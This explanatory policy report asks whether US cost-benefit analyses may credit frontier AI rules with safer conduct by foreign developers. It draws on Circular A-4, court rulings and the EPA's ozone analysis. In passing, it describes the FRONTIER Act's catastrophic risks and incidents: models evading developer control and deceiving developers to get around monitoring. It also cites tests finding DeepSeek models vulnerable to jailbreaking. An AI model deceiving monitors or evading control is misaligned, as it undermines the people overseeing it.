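# Counting the spread of US frontier AI rules abroad as a benefit of regulation

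## The question and the US rules it concerns

A frontier AI rule is a binding US requirement on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, meant to prevent catastrophes. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add federal ones. The rules apply primarily to American companies. They may also make developers elsewhere more careful, because those developers want American customers, because companies often prefer one policy worldwide, or because other governments copy US rules. A federal agency that issues a major rule has to estimate its benefits, so it has to decide whether to count the added care taken by a developer in Paris or Hangzhou.

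The harm at issue crosses borders easily. An attacker can use a Chinese model as readily as a Californian one to attack a hospital network in Ohio. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that was not publicly available, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition does not depend on where the developer trained the model.

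The main foreign developers are Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi in China. All six have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and the developer cannot recall. There is some evidence that their safeguards could be improved. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which indicated that DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those tests are more than a year old and cover only one of the six companies.

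If a US rule led a foreign developer to test its models better, Americans would be safer, and the rule could be credited with that benefit. But it is doubtful that a US rule would have this effect. Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* that guardrails on US companies alone will fall short if China has none, just as no single country can deal with the climate. He therefore wants an international effort. His argument assumes that a US rule has little influence on Chinese companies. An analyst who credits the rule with foreign benefits has to show that it influences companies abroad.

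Direct coverage means that the US rule legally binds a foreign developer, for instance because the developer offers a large enough model on the US market. A foreign spillover is a change in the conduct of developers abroad that the US rule causes without legally requiring it. For example, Mistral's incident reporting would be compliance if federal law required it, and a spillover if Mistral were exempt but adopted the same procedure because of the US rule.

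### When an agency must do the sums

A regulatory impact analysis is an agency's written estimate of a rule's costs and benefits. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires one for major rules, chiefly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. The agency submits the rule and the analysis to the White House budget office's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which can return them for more work. Circular A-4, the budget office's guidance on writing the analysis, also addresses effects outside the United States. The analyst measures costs and benefits against a baseline, the best estimate of what would happen without the rule.

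A frontier AI rule would cover only a handful of companies, so its compliance costs might stay below $100 million a year, the threshold for requiring a formal cost-benefit analysis. Its benefits could still reach that threshold. Lowering the yearly chance of a single $1 billion incident by ten percentage points is worth $100 million a year in expectation, before counting any deaths. However, it is unclear whether anyone could defend an estimate like ten percentage points.

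Only a federal agency's rule would trigger a Circular A-4 analysis. The executive order does not bind Congress or state legislatures, so California did not have to give the White House an estimate of SB 53's effects, even if the law changed conduct worldwide. Congress could likewise pass the FRONTIER Act without an analysis, but the Department of Commerce would need one when it wrote regulations under the act. An emergency order to one developer, which the bill also allows, would not need an analysis because it is a decision about a particular case.

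### How a rule spreads

The political scientist David Vogel named the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He used the term for the spread of a strict rule from a large market to other jurisdictions. Federal law let California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, and its market was too large for car makers to give up. They built cars to the stricter standard, other states adopted it, and national rules moved toward it. Vogel saw the same effect between countries. German car makers that already built cleaner cars for export to the United States had reason to support stricter limits in Europe, where their competitors were less prepared. He contrasted this with the common worry that trade pushes governments to compete by weakening their rules.

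In a 2012 article, "The Brussels Effect", Columbia law professor Anu Bradford described the same process with the European Union as the source. She argued that the EU sets rules for much of the world in fields such as data privacy and chemical safety, without negotiating with anyone, because global companies find it simplest to follow its rules everywhere. Her account is narrower than the popular version because she named five conditions that must hold, including a large market. Bradford also distinguished de facto spread, where companies follow a rule without being legally required to, from de jure spread, where other governments enact similar rules. De facto spread can lead to de jure spread, since a company that already pays to comply with a strict rule may lobby for its rivals to face the same rule.

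For a US frontier AI rule there are three channels to consider, and they need different evidence.

*Market access.* A foreign developer that wants American customers adjusts to American requirements. Some of these adjustments happen because the rules cover the developer directly, and only the rest count as spillover. For example, a developer too small for the rule to bind may still publish a safety framework because American banks or hospitals have come to expect one from every supplier. The less interest a developer has in US sales, the weaker this channel is.

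In *company-wide compliance*, a multinational changes its practice for the US market and then applies the new practice everywhere. Whether it does this depends on divisibility, which is how cheaply a company can comply in one market and not in others. A test that a developer runs once, before release, covers every copy of the model, whereas the developer can more easily switch on a filter on the model's answers in one country and leave it off in another.

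US rules can spread abroad when governments and standards bodies copy them. A foreign legislature may enact a similar law, or an international standards body may write the US requirements into a technical standard that companies and regulators then use. A government that was unwilling to act alone may also act because the United States acted first, a response called reciprocity. Rules that spread this way could reach a developer with no American customers, but the process is slow and depends on politics that no US agency controls.

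### The state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US law of this kind. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they test their models for catastrophic risk, guard against it, respond to dangerous incidents and secure their systems. As Singer and Phillips-Robins explained, the law lets each company choose its methods and then holds it to what it has written. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The framework must cover models that only the company's staff use. Developers must also publish information with each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or at once if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general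 can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

SB 53 requires developers to publish promises and keep them, but lets them choose their methods. This freedom matters for any claim about the law's effects abroad, because a foreign developer that copied the practice with a weak framework would gain little in safety.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It similarly requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of a developer's compliance with its safeguards. The audits begin in 2028.

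These laws already show copying within the United States. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft of a federal bill, from June 2026, borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws and from the Illinois bill. A Utah legislator, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring back a bill with published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. This copying is weak evidence about foreign governments, because the states share a legal system and a set of companies, and Broadband Breakfast reported that two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, helped shape the New York and Illinois bills. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws set a national standard before Congress acts. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" were watching California's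 experiment, but that was a few weeks after the signing, and a government can watch a law without enacting a similar one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the bill most likely to lead an agency to write this analysis. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The bill sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI, and developers in each higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tier below.

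| Duty | Developers covered | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Before or at release |
| Report of a critical safety incident to Commerce | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |
| Published risk framework | Large and very large | A year after enactment at the earliest; yearly review |
| Independent audit of compliance with the framework | Large and very large | Yearly |
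| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large and very large | Normally every three months |
| Registration with Commerce | Large and very large | Yearly renewal |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large | Report at least every six months |

Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Breaking these rules can cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

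Each year, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. A verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so each assessment is a small cost-benefit analysis. Verifiers need a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and must show that they are independent of the AI industry. When a verifier recommends corrective action, the developer has 14 days to answer in writing, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on the answer. A report to the Under Secretary draws on both documents.

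If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days in most cases. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations can lead to prison.

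Section 3 is the important part for a regulatory analyst. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations through public notice and comment. These would set minimum requirements for risk frameworks, govern the licensing and oversight of verifiers, and define which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. The minimum requirements are the most likely to matter abroad, since they could supply the content that SB 53 leaves to companies. Their influence will be hard to trace, though, because the text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate widely accepted national and international practices. A US framework and a foreign one may therefore look alike because both follow the same international standard.

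The timetable also leaves little time for original research on how developers in Beijing respond to American rules. If the bill became law on January 3, 2027, the day the next Congress convenes, all three sets of regulations would be due on July 2.

As of early December 2026, the bill is not law and its text is still changing. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page June draft, called the Great American AI Act, and then split it into separate bills. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four other members. In their statements, the sponsors talk about protecting Americans and keeping the country ahead in AI, but none of them claims that the bill would make foreign developers safer (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).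 The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and on November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. The biggest change is to preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. The original bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* makes plain that this clause is meant to target the California, New York and Illinois laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group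 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the revision would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. The outline would also widen independent verification and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

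At the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of the revision. Bills that have not passed die when a Congress ends, so unless the House and Senate both pass H.R. 9925 before January 3, it will have to be reintroduced under a new number. Rival bills are also pending, including Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead of the Commerce Department. Any of these bills would also have to get past President Trump, who has opposed guardrails on AI because he wants to win the race with China.

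## What federal guidance lets an agency count

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department will have to follow Circular A-4 when it estimates the value of its regulations. Whether a benefit belongs in that estimate depends on where the developer that changed its conduct is located and where the people who escaped harm live. The table varies both locations for one kind of harm, a cyberattack on a hospital.

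| | Harm avoided by US residents | Harm avoided by people abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct changes at home | OpenAI tests its models better, and an attack on a hospital in Ohio fails | OpenAI tests its models better, and an attack on a hospital in Lyon fails |
| Conduct changes abroad | Mistral tests its models better because of the US rule, and an attack on a hospital in Ohio fails | Mistral tests its models better because of the US rule, and an attack on a hospital in Lyon fails |

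Protection that the hospital in Ohio gets from OpenAI's testing is an ordinary domestic benefit. If the protection comes from Mistral's testing, the analyst has to show that Mistral acted because of the US rule. Evidence about Mistral could in principle settle that causal question, but it would not help decide whether a US agency should give weight to the welfare of French patients, which is the question the hospital in Lyon raises.

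Much of the American dispute over "global benefits" is about whether agencies should count benefits to foreigners. It grew out of climate policy, because a cut in American emissions helps people everywhere. Someone who thinks a US agency should count only benefits to Americans can still accept one that reaches Americans because another country adopted a similar rule. An analyst who wants to credit a frontier AI rule with such benefits therefore doesn't first have to show that foreigners' welfare should count.

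For some catastrophes, the estimated benefit depends heavily on whether an agency counts the welfare of people abroad. A pandemic started with help from an AI model would kill people in most countries, and the United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. Based on population alone, a global estimate of the deaths avoided would be more than 20 times the domestic one.

### The 2003 circular

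On September 17, 2003, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the version of Circular A-4 now in force. In two sentences on geography, OMB tells agencies to focus on the benefits and costs that accrue to "citizens and residents of the United States" and, if they choose to evaluate a rule that is likely to have effects beyond US borders, to report those effects separately.

The first sentence classifies a benefit by who receives it. A patient in Ohio is a US resident whether the safer model came from San Francisco or Paris, so on a plain reading the benefit belongs in the main estimate. Another part of the 2003 circular supports this reading, because OMB asked agencies to consider countervailing risks and important ancillary benefits, meaning favorable effects that are secondary to the rule's purpose. Safer conduct by a developer that the rule does not bind fits that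 definition. However, OMB wanted the same quality of evidence for ancillary benefits as for direct ones, and an analyst who looks for helpful side effects abroad has to look for harmful ones too.

Mistral's new testing procedure is itself an "effect beyond the borders", so a sceptical reviewer could ask the agency to move everything that follows from it out of the main estimate. In explaining why it wanted to revise the circular, OMB (2023) conceded that the 2003 language was potentially unclear on this point. The circular contrasts benefits to citizens and residents with effects beyond the borders, but some citizens live abroad, and events abroad can help or harm people at home.

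OMB also found that agencies had followed the 2003 approach inconsistently. They had long counted some costs and benefits to foreigners and left out others, often without explaining why. For instance, OMB itself had long used a global estimate of regulatory costs in trade matters. An American analysis could therefore include a foreign manufacturer's compliance costs while omitting benefits to foreigners.

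### The 2023 revision

The Biden administration replaced Circular A-4 in November 2023. When the draft came out that spring, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) singled out its geographic guidance as new. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* noted that OMB kept the international focus in the final version.

In its 2023 revision of *Circular No. A-4*, OMB told agencies to include all important effects on US citizens and residents when feasible and appropriate, including those that arise through a rule's impact on foreign entities. These effects could occur through markets, as when a foreign producer passes its compliance costs on to American customers, or outside them. OMB also listed effects on US strategic interests, including the possibility that a rule would induce "strategic reciprocity or other policy changes from actors abroad". It thought such effects particularly likely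 when a rule concerns a global public good, which benefits people everywhere whether or not they paid for it, such as protection against a pandemic.

The patients in Lyon got a more qualified answer. In many circumstances the primary analysis would still focus on US citizens and residents, and the agency could put effects on other people in a supplementary analysis. But OMB described four situations in which it might be particularly appropriate to include noncitizens abroad in the primary analysis:

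- Effects on them are a useful proxy for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate.
- Effects on them are a useful proxy for national interests, such as security or diplomacy, that estimates for individual Americans would miss.
- Regulating a harm on the basis of its global effects supports international cooperation, because it may lead other countries to follow suit or keep up their existing efforts.
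- Legal obligations, domestic or international, require or support a global calculation.

The item about cooperation is an argument about whose welfare an agency should count. If counting harm to the French makes France more likely to regulate, and French regulation protects Americans, then an agency that cares only about Americans has a reason to count harm to the French. This is the reciprocity argument from climate policy. An analyst who directly estimates how Mistral's conduct affects Americans doesn't need this argument, and using both could count the same benefit twice.

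Under OMB's guidance, an agency that counts benefits to noncitizens abroad should generally also count the compliance costs they bear. If an analysis of a frontier AI rule counted safer hospitals in Lyon as a benefit, it would also have to count Mistral's spending on testing as a cost. Even an analysis limited to effects on Americans should include the share of foreign producers' costs that reaches US customers or investors, unless the agency has evidence that none does.

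OMB also changed its guidance on how to attribute effects when one policy leads to another. In the draft, it wrote that if a rule induces later policy changes, the effects of those changes should generally be attributed to the later policies. If France copied a US rule, for example, the effects of the French law would be attributed to that law. In the final circular, OMB asked only that agencies keep induced changes out of the baseline, which leaves open whether agencies can credit their effects to the US rule.

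### What the critics said

OMB received 4,498 public comments on the draft, and an outside contractor recruited nine peer reviewers. Several reviewers broadly supported the geographic guidance, including the economists Kenneth Gillingham and Joseph Aldy. Gillingham thought it was clear and supported by the leading peer-reviewed literature. Other commenters objected, and OMB answered them one by one.

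The American Petroleum Institute and its co-signers accepted that an agency might predict a retaliatory tariff, but they thought that in other cases causally linking a rule to foreign reciprocity was "extremely speculative". A group of business organizations added that countries have a well-known incentive to free ride, or benefit from another country's efforts while doing nothing themselves. OMB replied that agencies should use the evidence in each context to determine whether reciprocity, free riding or neither was likely.

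Arthur Fraas and his co-authors proposed a stricter test, under which agencies would credit foreign reductions only if they came from binding agreements, not from goals or pledges. OMB declined, reasoning that the legal form of a commitment is only one piece of evidence about what a government will do. It wanted agencies to judge foreign governments' likely policies by the same standards they already use for US states' policies.

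OMB's position seems right to me as a matter of forecasting, since governments sometimes break treaties and sometimes act without one.

One advantage of the stricter test is that a reviewer can check whether it is met. A frontier AI rule would fail it today because there is no binding treaty on AI testing, and a company's voluntary change of policy would never pass.

Most of the other objections concerned foreigners' welfare. Two peer reviewers, W. Kip Viscusi and Glenn Blomquist, thought that estimates of effects on noncitizens abroad could be useful but should stay in an optional supplementary analysis. Carmakers wanted a separate domestic figure in every case and argued that an agency could always approximate one, for example from the US share of world GDP. OMB agreed that an agency could always do this but said the result would not always be reasonably accurate. Some commenters complained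 that foreigners bear almost none of the costs of US rules. OMB pointed out that foreigners own shares in American companies and make many of the goods that US rules cover.

Several commenters also doubted that agencies' statutes allow them to consider effects on foreigners at all. OMB distinguished the factors an agency may use to set a standard, which Congress can limit, from the effects the agency may describe in an analysis for the White House. Under this distinction, Commerce could report a benefit to French patients even if the FRONTIER Act did not let it tighten a requirement for their sake.

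### The return to the 2003 text

The revision lasted about 15 months. President Trump's Executive Order 14192, published in the Federal Register (2025) on February 6, 2025, directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and its accompanying documents and to reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so on February 12 in memorandum M-25-15. As of July 9, 2026, OMB's online list of memoranda showed no later one on Circular A-4. A March 2026 memorandum updated discount rates for Circular A-94, a separate guide to analyzing federal programs.

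The rescission of the 2023 circular matters less than it might seem for harm that Americans avoid because a foreign developer changed its conduct. The circular said explicitly that such benefits count, and an analyst now has to argue the point from the 2003 circular's focus on US citizens and residents and its instruction to consider ancillary benefits. The analyst can no longer cite OMB's language on strategic reciprocity. OMB's replies to the critics also have no official force, although the advice to look for evidence of both reciprocity and free riding is still sensible.

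Federal guidance no longer includes the four situations in which an agency could count benefits to foreigners in its primary analysis. An agency that wants to show those benefits has to report them separately.

### Why a large benefit may not help much

Executive Order 14192 also changed how a benefit estimate can help justify a rule. An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and it must offset the new rule's costs by eliminating existing costs. Since fiscal year 2026, OMB has set a yearly limit on the total costs that each agency may add.

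Benefits do not count in this budget. As acting head of OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), Jeffrey Clark (2025) wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* that an agency can offset a cost only with a cost saving. It cannot relabel an effect as a saving if it has traditionally treated that effect as a benefit, such as lower medical bills from a safety rule. Agencies must still assess benefits under the older Executive Order 12866, and may regulate only if the benefits justify the costs.

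Suppose a frontier AI rule cost developers $50 million a year. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* treats costs as permanent by default and discounts them at 7 percent, which gives a present value of about $714 million before any adjustment for the starting date. Commerce would have to find savings of the same size elsewhere, whether the rule's foreign spillover was worth nothing or $10 billion a year.

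A rule that costs less than $100 million a year can still fall under the order, because OIRA can designate a rule as significant if it raises novel legal or policy issues, as a frontier AI rule probably would. Commerce might then seek the national security exemption, but Clark interpreted it narrowly. The cost-benefit analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For a binding regulation, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is good cause to skip public notice and comment. The FRONTIER Act requires notice and comment for all three sets of regulations, so they would have trouble qualifying even if they greatly improved security.

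The bill's 180-day deadline would help a little more, because an agency facing an imminent deadline from Congress can issue its rule first and find the offsets as soon as practicable. Clark warned that this flexibility may not extend to discretionary provisions, and Commerce would have a lot of discretion over the minimum requirements for risk frameworks. OMB's director can also exempt a particular rule.

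The international spread of a rule could count in the cost budget in one way. Clark said that cooperation with foreign regulators may qualify as deregulatory if it lowers costs for people or companies in the United States. For example, if the European Union agreed to accept an American audit in place of its own, OpenAI would save the cost of a second audit, and Commerce might be able to claim the saving. The added safety of European models would still not count as an offset.

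Recent practice at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests that uncertain benefits may also carry less weight in the analysis itself. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency said that its dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, and that it would still estimate emissions reductions while it considered other methods. McCabe, who worked on air quality rules at the EPA under President Obama, objected in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (2026) that officials would have no clear way to compare costs with health benefits. She noted that economists had been refining the valuation methods since the 1980s.

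Commerce does not have to follow the EPA, but no one has decades of data on how foreign AI developers respond to American rules. If the administration considers the value of cleaner air too uncertain to put in dollars, it seems unlikely to accept a dollar figure for safer conduct by AI developers in Hangzhou.

The Department of Transportation took a different approach in April 2026. It wrote the ten-for-one requirement into its own regulations but also committed to providing, for each rulemaking, either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why none is warranted, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). The department can still issue a rule whose measured costs exceed its benefits if it explains why, and a benefit that nobody can put in dollars may matter in that explanation.

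### What courts have said

Courts do not enforce Circular A-4 directly, but they can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning was arbitrary, including the reasoning in any cost-benefit analysis the agency relied on. Three decisions bear on effects abroad. All concern energy or climate, and none of the courts decided whether an agency may count a foreign company's response to a US rule as a benefit.

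In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), makers of commercial refrigerators challenged new efficiency standards. An industry association argued that the department had compared global climate benefits with national costs, under a statute about national energy conservation. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the comparison as reasonable. The department had explained that carbon emitted in the United States affects the global climate, and the association had not identified any global costs that the department left out.

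In the table's terms, the refrigerator case was about conduct at home and harm avoided abroad. It gives some support to an agency that wants to count foreigners' welfare. But no one identified any foreign costs in that case, which would be harder to repeat for AI because Mistral could show what it spends on compliance. The court held only that the department's choice to count global benefits was reasonable, so another agency may be free to leave them out.

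*California v. Bernhardt* (2020) went further by rejecting an estimate of methane's harm that covered only the United States. The Bureau of Land Management had used the estimate to show that little damage would come from repealing most of a rule against wasting methane from oil and gas wells on public land. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal district judge in California, found this arbitrary and struck down the repeal. The estimate left out, among other things, harms to Americans that arise abroad, including those to US citizens and soldiers overseas, to American companies' foreign assets and suppliers, and to security.

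This reasoning supports counting harm that reaches Americans through other countries. But the judge was considering how physical damage spreads, and an analyst would need separate evidence that a US rule would influence a decision at Mistral. The judge's opinion also does not bind other courts.

The Supreme Court considered the value of acting alone in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued that Massachusetts had no standing to sue, because American car emissions were a small part of the problem and growth in China and India would probably offset any cut. The Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Stevens wrote that agencies do not usually solve massive problems at once, and that a domestic cut would slow the growth of global emissions whatever happened elsewhere.

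Fitzpatrick's complaint that guardrails on US companies would fall short without Chinese ones resembles the EPA's argument. The Court's answer suggests that partly reducing a global risk can still be worth something. This supports the case for a frontier AI rule's domestic benefits, which do not depend on anyone abroad following the American example, but it does not show that anyone will. The analogy is also imperfect, since a ton of carbon avoided in Ohio stays avoided, whereas an attacker who cannot get help from an American model may turn to a Chinese one.

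The EPA also argued that regulating cars at home might make it harder for the President to persuade developing countries to cut their own emissions. The Court did not decide whether that prediction was correct, but held that the President's authority in foreign affairs did not excuse the EPA from applying the Clean Air Act, and that the agency needed reasons grounded in the statute. An agency that expects a US rule to encourage other countries to adopt similar ones should likewise check that its statute lets it act on that expectation.

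## What past regulatory impact analyses did with foreign responses

No court has ruled on whether an agency can credit its rule with safer conduct abroad, so an earlier analysis that did so would be a useful precedent. Other countries adopted requirements similar to two older US rules at about the same time, but neither rule's analysis provides a clear precedent. The figures in the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals imply that other countries' cuts were worth more than $2 trillion to Americans, but the agency did not estimate how many of those cuts the US rule caused. The Coast Guard wrote in *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) that its rule for oil tankers would have a "significant global impact", but its summary of the costs and benefits contains no figure for that impact.

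Two rules are too few to establish that no agency has ever claimed such a benefit, but they show how easily a reader can confuse the different treatments of foreign responses. There are at least five such treatments, and a single analysis can contain several.

| Treatment | What it would look like for a frontier AI rule |
|---|---|
| Credited spread | Commerce estimates that the rule leads Mistral to test its models better than the law requires of it, and counts the harm avoided as a benefit |
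| Assumed participation | Commerce calculates the benefits if France and China adopt similar rules, without estimating whether the US rule leads them to do so |
| Mention without a number | Commerce writes that other countries may follow, and leaves it at that |
| Compliance by foreign sellers | Commerce counts the harm avoided because Mistral has to meet the rule in order to sell in the United States |
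| Adverse response | Commerce subtracts the harm that results when risky development moves to a country without a rule |

A past analysis would be a precedent for counting a foreign spillover only if it counted a US rule's spread abroad as a benefit. When foreign sellers comply with a US rule, the rule covers them directly, so agencies can count their compliance like any other.

### The ozone rule

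Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, car air conditioners, foam and solvents. Fire extinguishers often contained related chemicals called halons. Both can last for decades in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The gases spread around the world, so a kilogram released in Lyon does about as much damage to the ozone over Ohio as one released in Ohio.

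On September 16, 1987, the United States, 23 other nations and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty froze CFC use at 1986 levels from mid-1989, with cuts of 20 percent in 1993 and 50 percent in 1998. It also froze halon use from about 1992. The EPA wrote a rule to implement the treaty, and an executive order required the agency to compare the rule's costs and benefits.

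The agency started from a baseline in which no country controlled CFCs or halons. Their use would grow until 2050 and then level off, and the ozone layer would lose at least half its ozone by the end of the 21st century. This loss would cause about 3.7 million additional deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075.

To estimate a policy's benefits, the EPA projected CFC use in each region of the world, subtracted the cuts it expected, and used an atmospheric model to estimate how much ozone would remain. From this it calculated how many skin cancers and cataracts Americans would avoid, and how much damage to American crops, fisheries, plastics and ports would be prevented. It valued each death avoided at $3 million, raised that value as incomes grew, and discounted future benefits at 2 percent a year. Because the agency counted only harm in the United States, a cut in French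 CFC use could add to the total only by protecting Americans. It would be the same kind of benefit if testing by Mistral, a French AI company, prevented an attack on an Ohio hospital.

### What the EPA assumed about other countries

By July 1988, 37 nations had signed the Montreal Protocol but only two had ratified it, so the EPA had to guess how many would take part. It assumed 94 percent participation among other developed nations, measured by their 1986 CFC production, and 65 percent among developing nations. It also assumed that every participant would comply fully. Before the treaty, it had expected 80 percent participation from developed nations outside the Eastern bloc, and it raised the figure after the Soviet Union signed.

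The EPA also expected countries outside the treaty to use fewer CFCs than they otherwise would have. Once regulation was on the way, companies would stop developing new uses for CFCs and invest in alternatives, a shift the agency called technological rechanneling. Some of the new technology would reach countries outside the treaty, and manufacturers there would want to keep selling to developed countries. The agency therefore assumed that under the treaty, CFC use would grow at half its baseline rate in developing countries that didn't join and at three-eighths of its baseline rate in developed countries that didn't join.

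These fractions make a large difference over time. In the agency's baseline, CFC use grew by 2.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2050, which multiplies it by about 3.4. At half that rate, use would multiply by only about 1.9 and end up about 46 percent lower.

The EPA made this estimate of de facto spread seven years before Vogel published his account of the California effect. However, the estimate concerns the influence of a treaty that dozens of countries had signed and that restricted trade with non-signatories. The EPA also acknowledged that its participation and growth rates rested on qualitative judgments and that other assumptions were plausible.

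### What the United States could achieve alone

The agency also modelled a scenario in which the United States made the cuts the treaty required and no other country acted. The dollar figures below are present values in 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion in 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone depletion in 2075 | 50% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
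| Ozone depletion in 2100 | 50% | 49.0% | 1.2% |
| US skin cancer deaths avoided | – | 1.2 million | 3.65 million |
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

Americans gained $2,202 billion more with the treaty than from US action alone, or about 62 percent of their total gain under the treaty. Their costs were the same in both scenarios because the United States made the same cuts.

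US action alone would mostly have delayed ozone depletion, which would still have reached 49 percent by 2100, close to the figure with no controls. The EPA capped depletion at 50 percent because its model's data went no further, so the real gap between the two cases would have been wider. The EPA still found large benefits from the delay, because the ozone layer would have stayed thicker during the lifetimes of people who would otherwise have died of skin cancer.

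In this scenario, the EPA assumed that CFC use abroad would grow at its full baseline rate, meaning that a US rule without a treaty would have no influence on foreign companies. That seems too pessimistic, because American manufacturers would have developed substitutes for CFCs and some foreign companies would presumably have bought them. But the treaty already existed, so the agency presented the scenario only for comparison. Its assumption of no influence is better read as a simplification than as a finding about how US rules spread.

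### How much the US rule caused

An agency looking for a precedent could argue that the EPA credited its rule with other countries' CFC cuts. The EPA compared the treaty with a world in which nobody controlled CFCs and presented the whole difference as the benefit of regulation.

This argument is weak because the EPA assumed foreign participation in its model. To measure what the US rule contributed, the agency would have needed a scenario in which other countries carried out the treaty without the United States. Foreign cuts would have protected Americans in that scenario too, so the US rule would have been worth only the difference between that outcome and full participation. None of the agency's eight scenarios has the rest of the world acting without the United States.

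American participation may well have mattered to other governments. The treaty could take effect only once eleven nations accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a refusal by one of the largest consumers would have made it harder to bring into force. This makes American influence plausible but doesn't measure it. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports that when the agency proposed its rule in December 1987, its administrator, Lee Thomas, made his prediction for the ozone layer conditional on the world going forward with the treaty. The agency's analysts also treated foreign action as something the forecast depended on.

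The EPA wrote that an analysis should assess how alternative US actions would influence participation abroad. Yet it used the same participation rates, 94 and 65 percent, for every policy except US action alone. It varied only the growth of CFC use outside the treaty, which slowed more under stricter policies.

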